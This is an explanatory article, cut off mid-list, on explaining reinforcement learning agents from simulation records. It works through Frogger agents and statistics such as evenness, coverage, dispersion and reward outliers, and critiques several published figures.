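# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent from its behaviour in simulation

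## What does it mean to explain an agent from records of its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It suits tasks that require a series of decisions, such as playing a video game, driving a car or moving goods around a warehouse. A trained agent does not give reasons for its actions, which is a problem for its overseer, the person who must decide whether to trust, correct, retrain or stop it. One way to address this is to run the agent many times in simulation, record what happens, and compute from the records which situations it meets, what it does in them and what the outcomes are. This method belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make such agents understandable to people.

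### How the agent learns, and why it has no reasons to give

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up as a loop between an agent and an external environment. At each time-step the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. A single number, the reward, scores the step. The state is the full condition of the simulated world, and the observation is the part the agent perceives; in the simplest case the two are the same. The policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A trace is the record of one run, with its observations, actions and rewards in order.

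The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the average reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The agent's task is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

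The value function is the agent's estimate of that sum. V(s) is the discounted future reward to expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies a recursive equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts without knowing P or R. It tries actions and uses each observed step (s, a, r, s′) to bring its estimate of Q closer to the equation. After training, the agent simply takes the action with the highest Q.

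A value function records how much reward to expect, but not where that reward comes from. In the video game Frogger, the running example in what follows, a player moves a frog across a road and a river to a lilypad. Suppose that reaching the lilypad earns 5,000 points, each hop loses one point, and γ = 0.9. Ignoring everything after the arrival, the last hop has a value of 4,999. The hop before it has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 4,999, or about 4,498, and the one before that about 4,047. The lilypad's reward contributes to all three values, but the number 4,047 doesn't show that it came from a lilypad. A different future with the same discounted average, such as a gamble between a much larger prize and drowning, would have the same value. Working out how much each state and action contributed to a later reward is the credit assignment problem, which *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning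 Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) ranks among the hardest in learning to make sequential decisions. The value function solves this problem by summarising the future in a single number.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a trained agent stores no reasons for its actions. The agent does not need to plan, since it looks up an action or draws one from a distribution. At most, its tables record that one action is worth more than another. Information about how that difference arose is lost as the policy settles.

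### Behaviour and internals

Much of the field tries to explain how an agent's decision mechanism works. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Some methods train a decision tree to imitate a neural network, so that a person can read the tree instead. Others produce saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of the input to which a network responds most. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) uses saliency maps made by disturbing the input and measuring how much the output changes.

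A saliency map for a frog on the road might highlight the nearest car, but it would not show the overseer how often the frog gets into that position or what usually happens to it there. Those are facts about behaviour, and one can collect them without looking inside the network.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no formal definition of "behaviour" and that some papers use the word as a synonym for the policy. It proposes that a behaviour measure is any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with larger numbers for policies that exhibit the behaviour more strongly. Its best example is a music recommender that plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, in response to 10% of queries. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the fault is visible only across many queries and explaining a single action would not reveal it. This is a good argument for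 looking at many runs together, even for readers who reject the definition.

A measure in the sense of Rachum and colleagues, unlike one computed from records of behaviour, depends only on the probabilities with which the agent takes its actions. Their worked examples average these probabilities over a fixed set of observations. Such a measure needs no simulation, which saves computing time and removes a source of random variation, but it leaves out the consequences of the actions. Whether a frog that hops north gets run over depends on the traffic as well as the policy, and an overseer will usually want to know about such accidents. Traces contain both the actions and their results, but collecting them requires running the simulation often enough.

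The overseer wants to know what the agent does, where it is weak, what its goal is, and when to step in. The agent's "goal" can only mean the states to which its value function assigns the most reward. Researchers have studied this goal less than the other three topics. When Rachum and colleagues pooled the methods from three surveys, they counted 192 papers that explain a policy as a whole and 105 that explain single actions, but only three that examine what the agent is optimising.

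### Three levels of analysis

The approach in its present form goes back to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, a 2019 workshop paper by Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio from the research institute SRI International. With much the same questions in mind, they wanted to convey an agent's learned strategies, justify its decisions, show its preferences and goals, and identify when it might need advice. They use "interestingness element" to mean a situation or statistic that the analysis singles out for a person's attention.

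The analysis has three levels. The lowest describes the task in terms of how predictable the results of actions are and where rewards are unusually high or low. The middle level describes how the agent interacted with its environment, including how often and how recently it visited each state, how consistently it acted there, and what values it learned. The top level combines the other two to find, for example, states with a higher value than any state reachable from them in one step, likely routes from bad situations to good ones, and places where the learned values contradict what the designer expected. Even the lowest level draws on the agent's own traces, so it describes the task as this agent encountered it and omits any reward the agent never found.

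The longer paper by Sequeira and Gervasio sets out the interaction data, meaning everything that the analysis computes or stores from the traces:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n(s) | how many times the agent met state s |
| n(s, a) | how many times it took action a there |
| n(s, a, s′) | how many times state s′ followed |
| P̂(s′ \| s, a) | estimated transition probability, n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a) |
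| R̂(s, a) | average reward received for a in s |
| Q(s, a) and V(s) | learned values, with V(s) equal to the largest Q(s, a) |
| ΔQ(s, a) | average prediction error, where each error is r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) |
| τ(s) and τ(s, a) | the last time-step at which the agent met s, or took a there |

Here, s stands for what the agent observes. Sequeira and Gervasio assume that these observations suffice for the task and treat them as states.

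Suppose frogs have hopped north towards a log 200 times, landing on it 190 times and drowning 10 times. The estimated probability of landing is 190/200, or 0.95. Suppose also that the hop has a learned value of 4,000. When one frog drowns, the reward is −200 and a new frog starts from a state worth 3,000. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is −200 + 0.9 × 3,000 − 4,000 = −1,500, so the outcome was far worse than estimated.

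Most of this data is easy to collect. Algorithms such as Q-learning already maintain Q, and most of the rest requires only counters and running averages. If an algorithm does not learn one of the quantities, the analyses that need it cannot be run, but the others still can. The counts require a table with an entry for every state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) later adapted the approach to deep neural networks, where such a table is impractical.

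Sequeira and Gervasio caution that their analyses do not directly identify faults in the training or the policy, or prescribe a remedy. The analyses highlight parts of the behaviour for a person to interpret. For example, an agent may have rarely visited a state because it never explored that region, or because it died there early on and learned to keep away. The first would be a gap in its training and the second a success, but the visit count n(s) is the same in both cases. Explaining an agent from its records therefore means supplying evidence from which a person must still construct an explanation.

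### The Frogger game and its three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio designed three agents for Frogger, two of them with deliberate flaws. Because they knew the flaws in advance, they could check whether the analysis revealed them and, later, whether participants in a user study identified them.

The frog starts on a grass strip at the bottom of the screen. It has to cross a road, a second grass strip and a river, where it can only travel on floating logs, before it reaches the lilypads at the top. It can hop north, south, east or west. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, and the next level has faster cars and logs. A player has three lives and at most 100 moves per level, and loses a life by running out of moves, riding a log off the screen, jumping into the water or colliding with a car.

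The agents observe four features, one per direction, rather than the screen. Each feature takes one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or bounds (the edge of the playing area). That makes 6⁴ = 1,296 conceivable combinations, few enough for a table. Many different moments of the game therefore produce the same observation, and the same hop from that observation can end well or badly. Two settings determine how far away the agent can detect cars, one horizontally in the frog's own lane and one vertically in the lanes above and below.

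An arrival on a lilypad brings 5,000 points. A death costs 200, the loss of all lives costs 300, and every time-step costs one. The agents differ as follows:

- The optimized agent detects cars within 60 pixels horizontally and 40 vertically, ranges that the researchers tuned for high performance.
- The high-vision agent has ranges of 140 and 120 pixels. It stands for a machine with badly calibrated sensors.
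- The fear-water agent has the optimized agent's eyesight, but a death in the river costs it 10,000 points, twice what a lilypad is worth. It stands for a badly chosen reward.

### Training records and test records

Each agent trained with Q-learning for 2,000 games and then played another 2,000 as a test. A game ended when the agent lost its third life or after 300 time-steps. The training and test traces differ because an agent in training has to try actions to which it has not yet assigned a high value.

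Two methods produced this exploration. The first was a softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/β), where the "temperature" β fell from about 20 at the start to about 0.05 at the end. If the values of two actions differ by one point, the better one is only about 1.05 times as likely as the other at the starting temperature. At 0.05, the setting for the tests, it is about 485 million times as likely, so the agent in effect always takes it. The second method was optimistic starting values. The optimized and high-vision agents began with every Q set to 5,000, so an untried action looked as good as a lilypad until experience lowered its value. The fear-water agent began with every Q set to zero.

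Training records show how the agent explored and what it once found difficult, while test records show the policy it ended up with. Sequeira and Gervasio analysed all 4,000 games per agent to capture both. They showed people video clips only from the test games, because a clip of a mistake made while exploring would have misrepresented the finished agent.

Pooling training and testing records can mislead, however. Suppose that in one state an agent tried each of the four actions 25 times in training, then went north on all 100 visits in testing. The pooled counts give north 125 times out of 200, or 62.5%, which looks like hesitation even though the agent always went north in testing. Sequeira and Gervasio defend the pooled figure because it retains traces of situations that were hard to learn, and that is a fair use of it. But an overseer who must decide about the finished agent would do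 better with separate tables, because a pooled one cannot distinguish past exploration from present indecision.

### What the three agents did

Over the 2,000 test games the agents produced these results:

| Agent | Mean level reached | River deaths | Car deaths | Time-outs | Lives lost | Mean steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 | 288 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 | 291 |
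| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 | 222 |

The high-vision agent reacts to distant cars and crosses the road cautiously. Cars hit it less often than they hit the other agents, but it runs out of moves about 1.5 times per game. Because it sees farther, it reaches fewer than half as many levels as the optimized agent.

The fear-water agent never passed level 1. It lost all three lives in each of its 2,000 games, for a total of 6,000. It can cross the road, but on the grass strip before the river, a hop into the water has a far lower value than any other action, and the agent does not jump onto the logs either. It stays near the strip until a car hits it or its moves run out.

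The column of river deaths is badly misleading on its own. The best of the three agents drowns by far the most, about 1.2 times per game, because it crosses the river repeatedly at rising speed. The agent with no drownings never tries to cross. A count of failures has to be compared with how often the agent was in a position to fail, using the visit counts n(s).

The fear-water agent also differs from the optimized one in two ways, the penalty and the starting values. Sequeira and Gervasio set the starting values to zero to keep the agent from reaching a lilypad through exploration alone. Its record is a useful example of a failed policy with a known design, but it cannot show how much of the failure the penalty would have caused by itself.

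## What do the records show about the task?

The lowest level of the analysis describes the task, which an overseer needs to understand before judging the policy. An agent that often drowns may be choosing badly, or the river may be impossible to cross safely every time given what the agent can see. The calculations use only counts and averages, but the results are easy to misread.

### Measuring how predictable an action is

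For each action a in a state s, the counts of the next states s′ give the estimated transition probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a). Evenness measures how widely these probabilities spread over the next states. The pair (s, a) is a certain transition if its evenness is below a low threshold and an uncertain transition if it is above a high one. Pairs in between get no label. Sequeira and Gervasio set the thresholds at 0.03 and 0.9 for Frogger.

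Evenness starts from the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the next states that occurred. If the same state always follows, p = 1 and H = 0. If N next states are equally likely, each has p = 1/N and H = ln N. No other distribution over N states has a higher entropy, because the logarithm is concave: Σ p ln(1/p) can't exceed ln(Σ p × 1/p), which is at most ln N. Dividing by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1:

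evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N.

When only one next state is possible, the formula becomes 0/0, and the sensible convention is to set the evenness to 0.

The measure comes from ecology, where it is named after the Canadian statistical ecologist E. C. Pielou. Ecologists use it to describe how equally the individuals in a community are divided among its species. A meadow with 25 plants of each of four species has an evenness of 1, and one with 97 plants of one species and one of each of the other three has an evenness of 0.12. Here the next states take the place of the species. The same formula also measures the evenness of the agent's visits to states and its choices of action.

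Of the 200 hops towards a log, 190 landed and 10 ended in the river. If each outcome counts as one next state, the entropy is 0.199. Dividing this by ln 2, or 0.693, gives an evenness of 0.29, so the hop is neither certain nor uncertain by the Frogger thresholds.

### The choice of N

N could be the number of states that followed this particular pair, or the number of states the agent met anywhere. The optimized agent met 348 different observations, and the choice makes a large difference:

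| Next-state probabilities | Evenness, N = states that followed | Evenness, N = 348 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.034 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

Each row has the same entropy in both columns. With N = 4, the distribution in the top row is well above the threshold for counting a transition as certain. With N = 348, it just qualifies, and the hop that drowns one frog in twenty comes close. A fair coin flip between two states, the most unpredictable two-way result possible, scores only 0.12 with N = 348.

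Sequeira and Gervasio define N as the size of the set over which the distribution runs, but they do not specify which set that is for transitions. They sum only over elements with a probability above zero. This suggests that the set also includes states that never followed, since any state that did follow would have an estimated probability above zero.

The reported results suggest instead that N was most likely the number of next states that followed the pair, or something close to it. If N were 1,296, the number of conceivable observations, the optimized agent could not have any uncertain transitions. Even an equal spread over all 348 observations it met would have an evenness of ln 348 / ln 1,296, or 0.82, but the paper reports nine pairs at 0.9 or above. If N were 348, a score of 0.9 would require at least 348^0.9, or about 194, different observations to follow a single hop. That is more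 than half of all the observations the agent met, which is hardly credible for a frog that moves one square.

On that reading, the label "certain" is very strict. With two possible next states, it applies only if the rarer one occurs in at most about 0.3% of cases. The label "uncertain" covers very different situations, since two equally likely next states and forty equally likely ones both score 1.0.

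One can avoid choosing N by reporting exp(H), which ecologists call the true diversity. This is the effective number of next states, which is about 1.2 for the distribution in the top row of the table, 2 for the coin flip and 40 for the equal spread over forty states. An overseer who wants to compare agents would benefit from asking for this number, or at least for the N used to calculate each evenness score.

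### Certain and uncertain transitions in Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio found these numbers of pairs beyond the two thresholds:

| Agent | Certain transitions (evenness at most 0.03) | Uncertain transitions (at least 0.9) | Different observations met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 25 | 9 | 348 |
| High-vision | 26 | 20 | 390 |
| Fear-water | 3 | 5 | 194 |

The fear-water agent has fewer uncertain transitions than the others, but it also met far fewer observations. With four actions per observation, it can have at most 776 observation-action pairs, against 1,392 for the optimized agent. Uncertain transitions make up about 0.6% of the possible pairs for both agents. The two agents differ more in their certain transitions, which make up 0.4% of the possible pairs for the fear-water agent and 1.8% for the optimized agent. The high-vision agent has about the same share of certain transitions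 as the optimized agent and twice the share of uncertain ones.

These percentages assume that the agents tried every action in every observation, so the true shares may be somewhat higher, though they are small either way. The labels mark the extremes, and a different threshold would change the counts.

The analysis can also score a single feature, such as a car to the north, by averaging the evenness over all the observations that contain it. This shows which objects make the agent's surroundings hard to predict. However, the average as defined gives an observation the agent met twice the same weight as one it met 10,000 times.

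### Why a transition can look uncertain

Evenness can be high because the world is random, because the agent cannot see enough to tell two states apart, or because the records contain too few visits. Each cause needs a different response, but the cause cannot be identified from the evenness value alone.

Frogger has fairly little inherent randomness. Each hop moves the frog exactly 40 pixels. The program draws a random interval for the arrival of logs at the start of a game, but someone who knew the position and speed of every car and log could probably predict the outcome of most hops. In a dice game, an overseer could not predict the next roll however much information they had, and could only decide whether the risk is acceptable.

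Much of the uncertainty in the Frogger records must therefore come from the agents' limited view. Their four features don't include the level or the speed of the traffic. Suppose a certain hop always succeeds at level 1 and always fails at level 5, and the agent makes it equally often at both. The records give each outcome a probability of 0.5 and the pair an evenness of 1.0, although the outcome is certain at either level. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a real case, in which a hop north near the left edge of the road is especially unpredictable for the high-vision agent. Most cars drive from west to east, so they enter the screen at that edge, and the agent cannot see them before they enter, even with its long range. An empty square to the north may stay empty or may soon contain a car.

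This also means that two agents in the same game can have different transition probabilities for the same pair. The fear-water agent's test records contain only level 1 traffic, while the optimized agent's records mix the speeds of several levels, so their estimates can differ without either being wrong.

Too few visits can produce either label by chance. Suppose an agent has taken an action in some state only twice. If the two visits led to different states, each has an estimated probability of 0.5 and the evenness is 1.0, the highest possible. If both led to the same state, the evenness is 0, the lowest possible. When the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, as for the hop towards the log, the true evenness is 0.29. But the two visits will lead to different states with a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, so the action will look completely uncertain about one time in ten and completely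 certain the rest of the time.

False certainty is the more likely error here, and probably the more dangerous one. Small samples tend to miss rare outcomes, just as small ecological samples tend to miss rare species. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if n independent visits all ended the same way, some other outcome may still have a probability of up to about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 100 identical results, the frog could still drown 3% of the time, which would mean an evenness of 0.19. To be confident that a pair with two possible outcomes meets the 0.03 threshold, we need about 1,000 visits that all end the same way. The evenness should therefore always appear next to the visit count n(s, a).

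Counting doesn't work when the agent observes something like a camera image, because hardly any state occurs twice. A learned model has to estimate the uncertainty instead.

An overseer can use a simulator to tell the causes apart. If the simulator can save and restore its full state, including any random numbers already drawn, the overseer can return to the same moment many times, repeat the action and let the remaining randomness vary. If the results differ, the world is random. If they don't, the overseer can sort the existing records by something the agent could not see, such as the level. If the evenness then falls sharply within each group, the missing information was probably the cause, and a better sensor might help. This check needs plenty of data because sorting makes the groups smaller, and a group with a single visit has an evenness of 0 whatever the cause.

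The cause of the agent's uncertainty also affects whether a person can help. Sequeira and Gervasio propose that an agent could ask a person for assistance when it is very uncertain. A person watching the whole screen can judge the speed of the logs and may well give good advice. If the uncertainty came from a roll of dice, the person would know no more than the agent.

### Unusual rewards

Evenness doesn't measure whether outcomes are good or bad. A hop that kills the frog once in a hundred tries and otherwise always leads to the same state has an evenness of only 0.08, while one that leads equally often to two harmless observations has an evenness of 1.0. The analysis of the task therefore also includes rewards.

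A pair is a reward outlier if its average reward R̂(s, a) lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the overall average:

|R̂(s, a) − r̄| > λσ,

where r̄ is the overall average, σ the standard deviation and λ a number that the analyst chooses. With λ = 2.5, Sequeira and Gervasio found nine reward outliers for the optimized agent, seven for the high-vision agent and two for the fear-water agent.

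Suppose an agent has 1,000 pairs. Ten always lead to a lilypad and have an average reward of 4,999, twenty always end in death and average −201, and the remaining 970 are ordinary moves that average −1. If each pair has equal weight, the overall average is 45 and the standard deviation is about 499, so the limits are roughly −1,202 and 1,292. All ten lilypad hops are outliers, but none of the deadly moves is. The lilypad's reward is 25 times as large as the penalty for a death, and it raises the standard deviation so much that −201 is only half a standard deviation below the average. The nine outliers of the optimized agent are therefore probably all hops onto lilypads.

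With the fear-water agent's penalty of 10,000 for drowning and no lilypads, the same calculation would flag the twenty deadly pairs if all of them ended in the river. But averaging can hide even this penalty. A hop that drowns the frog once in a hundred tries has an average reward of −101, well within the limits. Someone looking for dangerous moves should count the deaths directly, or at least analyse gains and losses separately.

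The same test can be run on single features. For example, several observations may have a lilypad to the north and differ only in what is on the other sides. Each may be too rare to give a reliable average, but pooling them can show how much reward the agent receives when there is a lilypad to the north.

Sequeira and Gervasio accept that the records omit any reward the agent never found, because they want to analyse a particular history of interaction rather than model the game accurately. For example, the fear-water agent reached no lilypads, so its table of average rewards should not include the 5,000 points for reaching one, even though that is the purpose of the game.

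If the agent never tried action a in state s, n(s, a) is zero and the average is undefined. The entry should stay blank. Storing a zero would make the untried move look better than an ordinary hop, because every real move in Frogger loses at least one point. The overseer, unlike the agent, can usually also read the reward rules in the simulator's code and compare them with the rewards in the traces. For the fear-water agent, this comparison would reveal the missing lilypads before any analysis of its policy.

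## What does the distribution of visited states show?

The middle level of the analysis examines the agent rather than the task, and its simplest measurements show where the agent spends its time. If a frog never leaves the road, an overseer can discover this by counting how often it visits each state, without knowing anything about its value function. These counts estimate the state-visitation distribution, which is the share of time-steps an agent spends in each state when it follows a particular policy.

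### From counts to a distribution

For runs of T steps, the distribution for a policy π is

d(s) = (1/T) Σ P(sₜ = s | π),

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1, and P(sₜ = s | π) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. To estimate d(s) from the traces, one divides the visit count n(s) by the total number of visits to all states. If frogs spend 30,000 of 600,000 recorded steps in one state, its estimated share is 5%.

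A discounted form gives more weight to earlier steps:

d_γ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

where t now runs from 0 without limit. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For the estimate, each visit at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1, and the total of these weights replaces the total number of visits.

The discounted form matches what the agent maximises. Multiplying each state's share by the average reward there, summing the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives the expected sum of discounted rewards. But with γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight, and a game of Frogger lasts almost 300 steps. The discounted distribution would cover little more than the frog's first attempt to cross the road, so an overseer interested in whole games needs the plain shares.

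The discounted form can still help justify a single action. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a method by Khan, Poupart and Black that compares how often the agent would reach high-reward states after the best action and after the alternatives. For a frog beside a log, the explanation might be that hopping north leads to a lilypad far more often than hopping east. Sequeira and Gervasio object that such explanations can be long and that people without technical training may struggle to understand utility.

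Counting steps overstates how much evidence there is. A frog that lingers in one place for 80 steps adds 80 visits to the records, but they all come from a single stretch of one game. The accuracy of the estimated visitation distribution therefore depends more on the number of games than on the number of steps. Even a perfect estimate would not identify the policy, because different policies can produce the same distribution.

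### Coverage

Coverage is the share of possible states that the traces contain. Sequeira and Gervasio define it for observations, as the share of all possible combinations of features that the agent encountered. However, the formula in their accepted manuscript adds up the visit counts n(s) and divides the total by the number of possible observations. This gives the average number of visits per observation. The optimized agent's test games alone contain about 576,000 steps, so with 1,296 conceivable observations the formula would give at least 444. The definition calls for the number of different observations instead:

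coverage = (number of observations with n(s) > 0) / (number of possible observations).

The published results for Frogger are as follows, with two calculated rows added:

| Measure | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different observations met | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Coverage as reported | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Share of 1,296 combinations (calculated) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
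| Dispersion | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Effective number of observations (calculated) | 96 | 105 | 47 |
| Frequent observations (at least 15,000 visits) | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Infrequent observations (at most 150 visits) | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Ancient observations (not met recently) | 2 | 6 | 16 |

The reported coverage is about a third of what the corrected formula gives, and no single number of possible observations would produce all three reported values. Allowing for rounding, the optimized agent's coverage of 0.09 requires between about 3,660 and 4,090 possible observations, the high-vision agent's coverage requires between 4,110 and 4,590, and the fear-water agent's requires between 2,980 and 3,530. The paper does not explain the difference, so the numbers of observations are safer to use than the reported coverage.

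Even 1,296 is too large a denominator, because many of the combinations cannot occur. For example, the frog cannot be at the northern and southern edges of the screen at once. A lilypad can probably appear only to the north, since a new frog starts at the bottom after each arrival. If so, at most 6 × 5³ = 750 combinations remain, and the optimized agent's coverage would be at least 46% rather than 27%, with no change in its behaviour.

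The high-vision agent encountered the most distinct observations, although the optimized agent plays far better. The high-vision agent's longer range probably produced extra combinations, since it can detect cars in several directions when the optimized agent would detect none. How many distinct observations an agent encounters therefore depends on its sensors as well as on where it goes.

Coverage can only rise as the records grow, so a fair comparison needs records of equal length. A state visited once also counts as much as one visited 15,000 times. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a standard estimate of how much the records are still missing. The probability that the next visit will be to a new state is roughly the number of states seen exactly once divided by the total number of visits. With six such states in 600,000 visits, the probability would be about one in 100,000. The estimate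 only holds while the agent keeps the same policy in the same conditions, and it is less reliable because successive steps are not independent.

### Dispersion

Dispersion measures how evenly an agent visits the states. The optimized and high-vision agents both have a dispersion of 0.78, and the fear-water agent, which never reaches a lilypad, has 0.73. An overseer who saw only these numbers would conclude that all three agents spread their time in much the same way.

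The difference between the best and worst agents is much clearer in the effective number of observations, exp(H). Since evenness is H / ln N, exp(H) equals N raised to the power of the evenness. If N is the number of observations each agent met, the results are 348^0.78 ≈ 96, 390^0.78 ≈ 105 and 194^0.73 ≈ 47. The optimized agent's visits are as varied as an equal spread over 96 observations, about twice the fear-water agent's 47. The difference is less clear in dispersion because that measure divides each agent's entropy by the maximum for its own set of observations, and the fear-water agent's set is much smaller.

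These effective numbers are calculated from the published figures and depend on the choice of N. The visit counts support the choice made here. If N were 1,296, a dispersion of 0.73 would give the fear-water agent an effective number of about 187, nearly all of the 194 observations it met. But 35 of those observations had at most 150 visits each and together account for only about 1% of its visits, so the effective number cannot exceed about 167.

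High evenness is neither good nor bad in itself. A robot in a warehouse with 100 squares might pick one of four directions at random at each step, and stay put whenever it hits a wall. In the long run it will visit all the squares equally often, so its evenness will approach 1, although any delivery it makes is by chance. A competent robot that always takes the same 12-square route to the loading dock has an evenness of ln 12 / ln 100, or 0.54. If N counts only the squares it visited, its evenness is also 1, so evenness does not distinguish the two robots.

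But random behaviour doesn't always produce high evenness. A frog hopping at random would often die on the road and start again at the bottom, so it would probably see little of the river. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore suggest that uneven visits could come from the dynamics of the environment or from how much the agent explored. An overseer can separate these explanations to some extent by running a random policy in the same simulator and comparing its distribution of visited states with the agent's.

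The Frogger figures also combine training and test data, as does the Frogger example in *Interestingness XRL*, SRI International's code library for these analyses. Suppose an agent visits 100 states equally often in training, then only 10 of them, equally often, in a test of the same length. The combined data give an evenness of 0.86 and an effective number of states of about 53, although the trained agent uses only 10.

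### Frequent, rare and abandoned states

Coverage and dispersion each reduce the distribution to one number, so the overseer has to look at particular states to find out what the agent was doing. The analysis can select states with visit counts above or below a threshold, or the k most and k least visited. It can do the same for actions and transitions, using n(s, a) and n(s, a, s′). Count thresholds need adjusting to the length of the records, because doubling the number of games would move some observations out of the infrequent group even if the policy didn't change.

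The states an agent visits frequently show its typical behaviour. The optimized agent is often on the road or on the river, where it sees logs. The high-vision agent is often on the road, with cars in view, and the fear-water agent is often on the road or the middle grass strip. Comparing these lists of states with the layout of the game would suggest that the fear-water agent has trouble with the river. The library can also draw heat maps of the agent's locations, which may be easier to read than lists of features.

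An agent can visit a state often for reasons unrelated to its preferences. In Frogger, every new frog starts at the bottom of the screen, so an agent that keeps dying will be there often.

Infrequent states are harder to interpret. An agent may rarely visit a state because it explored poorly, because it learned to avoid the state, or because the environment rarely produces it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent could ask a person for guidance here too. Their high-vision agent, however, rarely reaches some states because of a choice it made earlier. It avoids the left side of the road, where cars enter the screen, so it reaches the river mostly on the right, and its least frequent observations occur on logs near the left edge. Advice about logs would not address its choice on the road.

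A state that the agent meets occasionally throughout its history can have the same visit count as one that it met often at first and then abandoned. Recency can separate these cases. The analysis labels a state "ancient" if its last visit, τ(s), was in the first 40% of the recorded time-steps. If training and test games were about equally long, that period ended around the 1,600th training game. By then the softmax temperature had fallen below 0.06 and random exploration had practically ended, so the ancient states are mostly those that the agent stopped meeting as its policy settled.

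The fear-water agent has 16 of them, or 8% of the observations it encountered, against 2 for the optimized agent. It also has by far the largest share of infrequent observations, at 18% against 2%. Sequeira and Gervasio relate both results to how quickly this agent learned to avoid the logs. This is useful to an overseer because it shows that the agent did encounter parts of the game that it later stopped visiting.

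A weakness of recency is that τ(s) records only the last visit. If an agent visited a state 99 times early in training and once more by accident in its final game, the state no longer counts as ancient. Counting visits separately for each block of, say, 500 games would still show the decline.

### Features that occur together

Sequeira and Gervasio also look for features that often appear in the same observation, with a method that retailers use to find products customers buy together. They treat each visit to an observation as a shopping basket and features such as "car to the north" as the products in it, so an observation counts once for each visit.

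The Jaccard index measures how strongly a set of features is associated. It is the number of visits in which all the features are present, divided by the number in which at least one is. Suppose there is a car to the north in 3,000 visits, a car to the south in 2,500, and both in 1,500. The index is 1,500 / (3,000 + 2,500 − 1,500), or 0.375, just below the threshold of 0.4 for Frogger.

Lift compares how often two features occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

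lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A lift of 1 means no association. In the example, the lift is 0.15 / (0.30 × 0.25) = 2, so the two cars appear together twice as often as they would if they appeared independently.

The Jaccard index and lift can give conflicting results. If two features each occur in 80% of visits and both occur in 62%, the Jaccard index is 0.63, well above the threshold. But the lift is 0.97, so the features occur together slightly less often than they would by chance. The index is high only because both features are common, as "empty" may well be in Frogger.

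Sequeira and Gervasio found five strongly associated sets of features for the optimized agent, six for the high-vision agent and four for the fear-water agent. From such sets they derived rules of the form "if A, then B" and kept those with a lift of at least 0.8, which left 14 rules for the optimized agent and three for each of the others. Lift is usually defined so that independent features have a value of 1, so a threshold of 0.8 admits rules whose features are independent or occur together somewhat less often than chance. An overseer should therefore look at the lift of each rule rather than the number of rules.

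These associations may reveal regularities in the environment or limits in the agent's perception. If a sensor's range is so long that it nearly always detects cars to the north and south together, detecting the second car adds little information. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest that the rules can provide causal explanations, which overstates what the rules show. Lift is the same for "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", so it cannot indicate the direction of causation. Cars to the north and south occur together because the frog is in the middle of the road, and neither car's presence causes the other's.

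### Choosing a policy for an epidemic

Researchers have also used these measurements to rank learning algorithms. In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) used SRI International's library to analyse agents that set public policy in a simulated epidemic. Each run lasts 100 days and has 1,000 residents who go to work or school, shop and decide whether to wear masks. Every seven days, the agent chooses when to start a lockdown and how long it should last, and does the same for vaccination drives in three age groups.

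The agent observes the share of residents who are mildly infected, the share who are in hospital, and the share of households that have fallen into poverty. These shares are continuous, so Gaur and colleagues divided each into five ranges, which gives 125 combinations, or states. They considered only 45 of these possible, mainly because the simulation never has more than 10% of residents in hospital. The top range runs from 20% to 100%, so an outbreak with 25% of residents mildly infected can count as the same state as one with 90%.

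They compared two algorithms for continuous actions, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its refinement, twin delayed DDPG (TD3). Each had four versions: a plain one, one with uncertainty in the actions, one with uncertainty in the states, and one with both. The uncertainty represents the fact that people do not follow orders exactly and officials cannot measure infections precisely. The ranking combines five measures:

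- the mean reward in training;
- state coverage in training;
- "unified coverage", which combines the coverage of states with that of state-action pairs;
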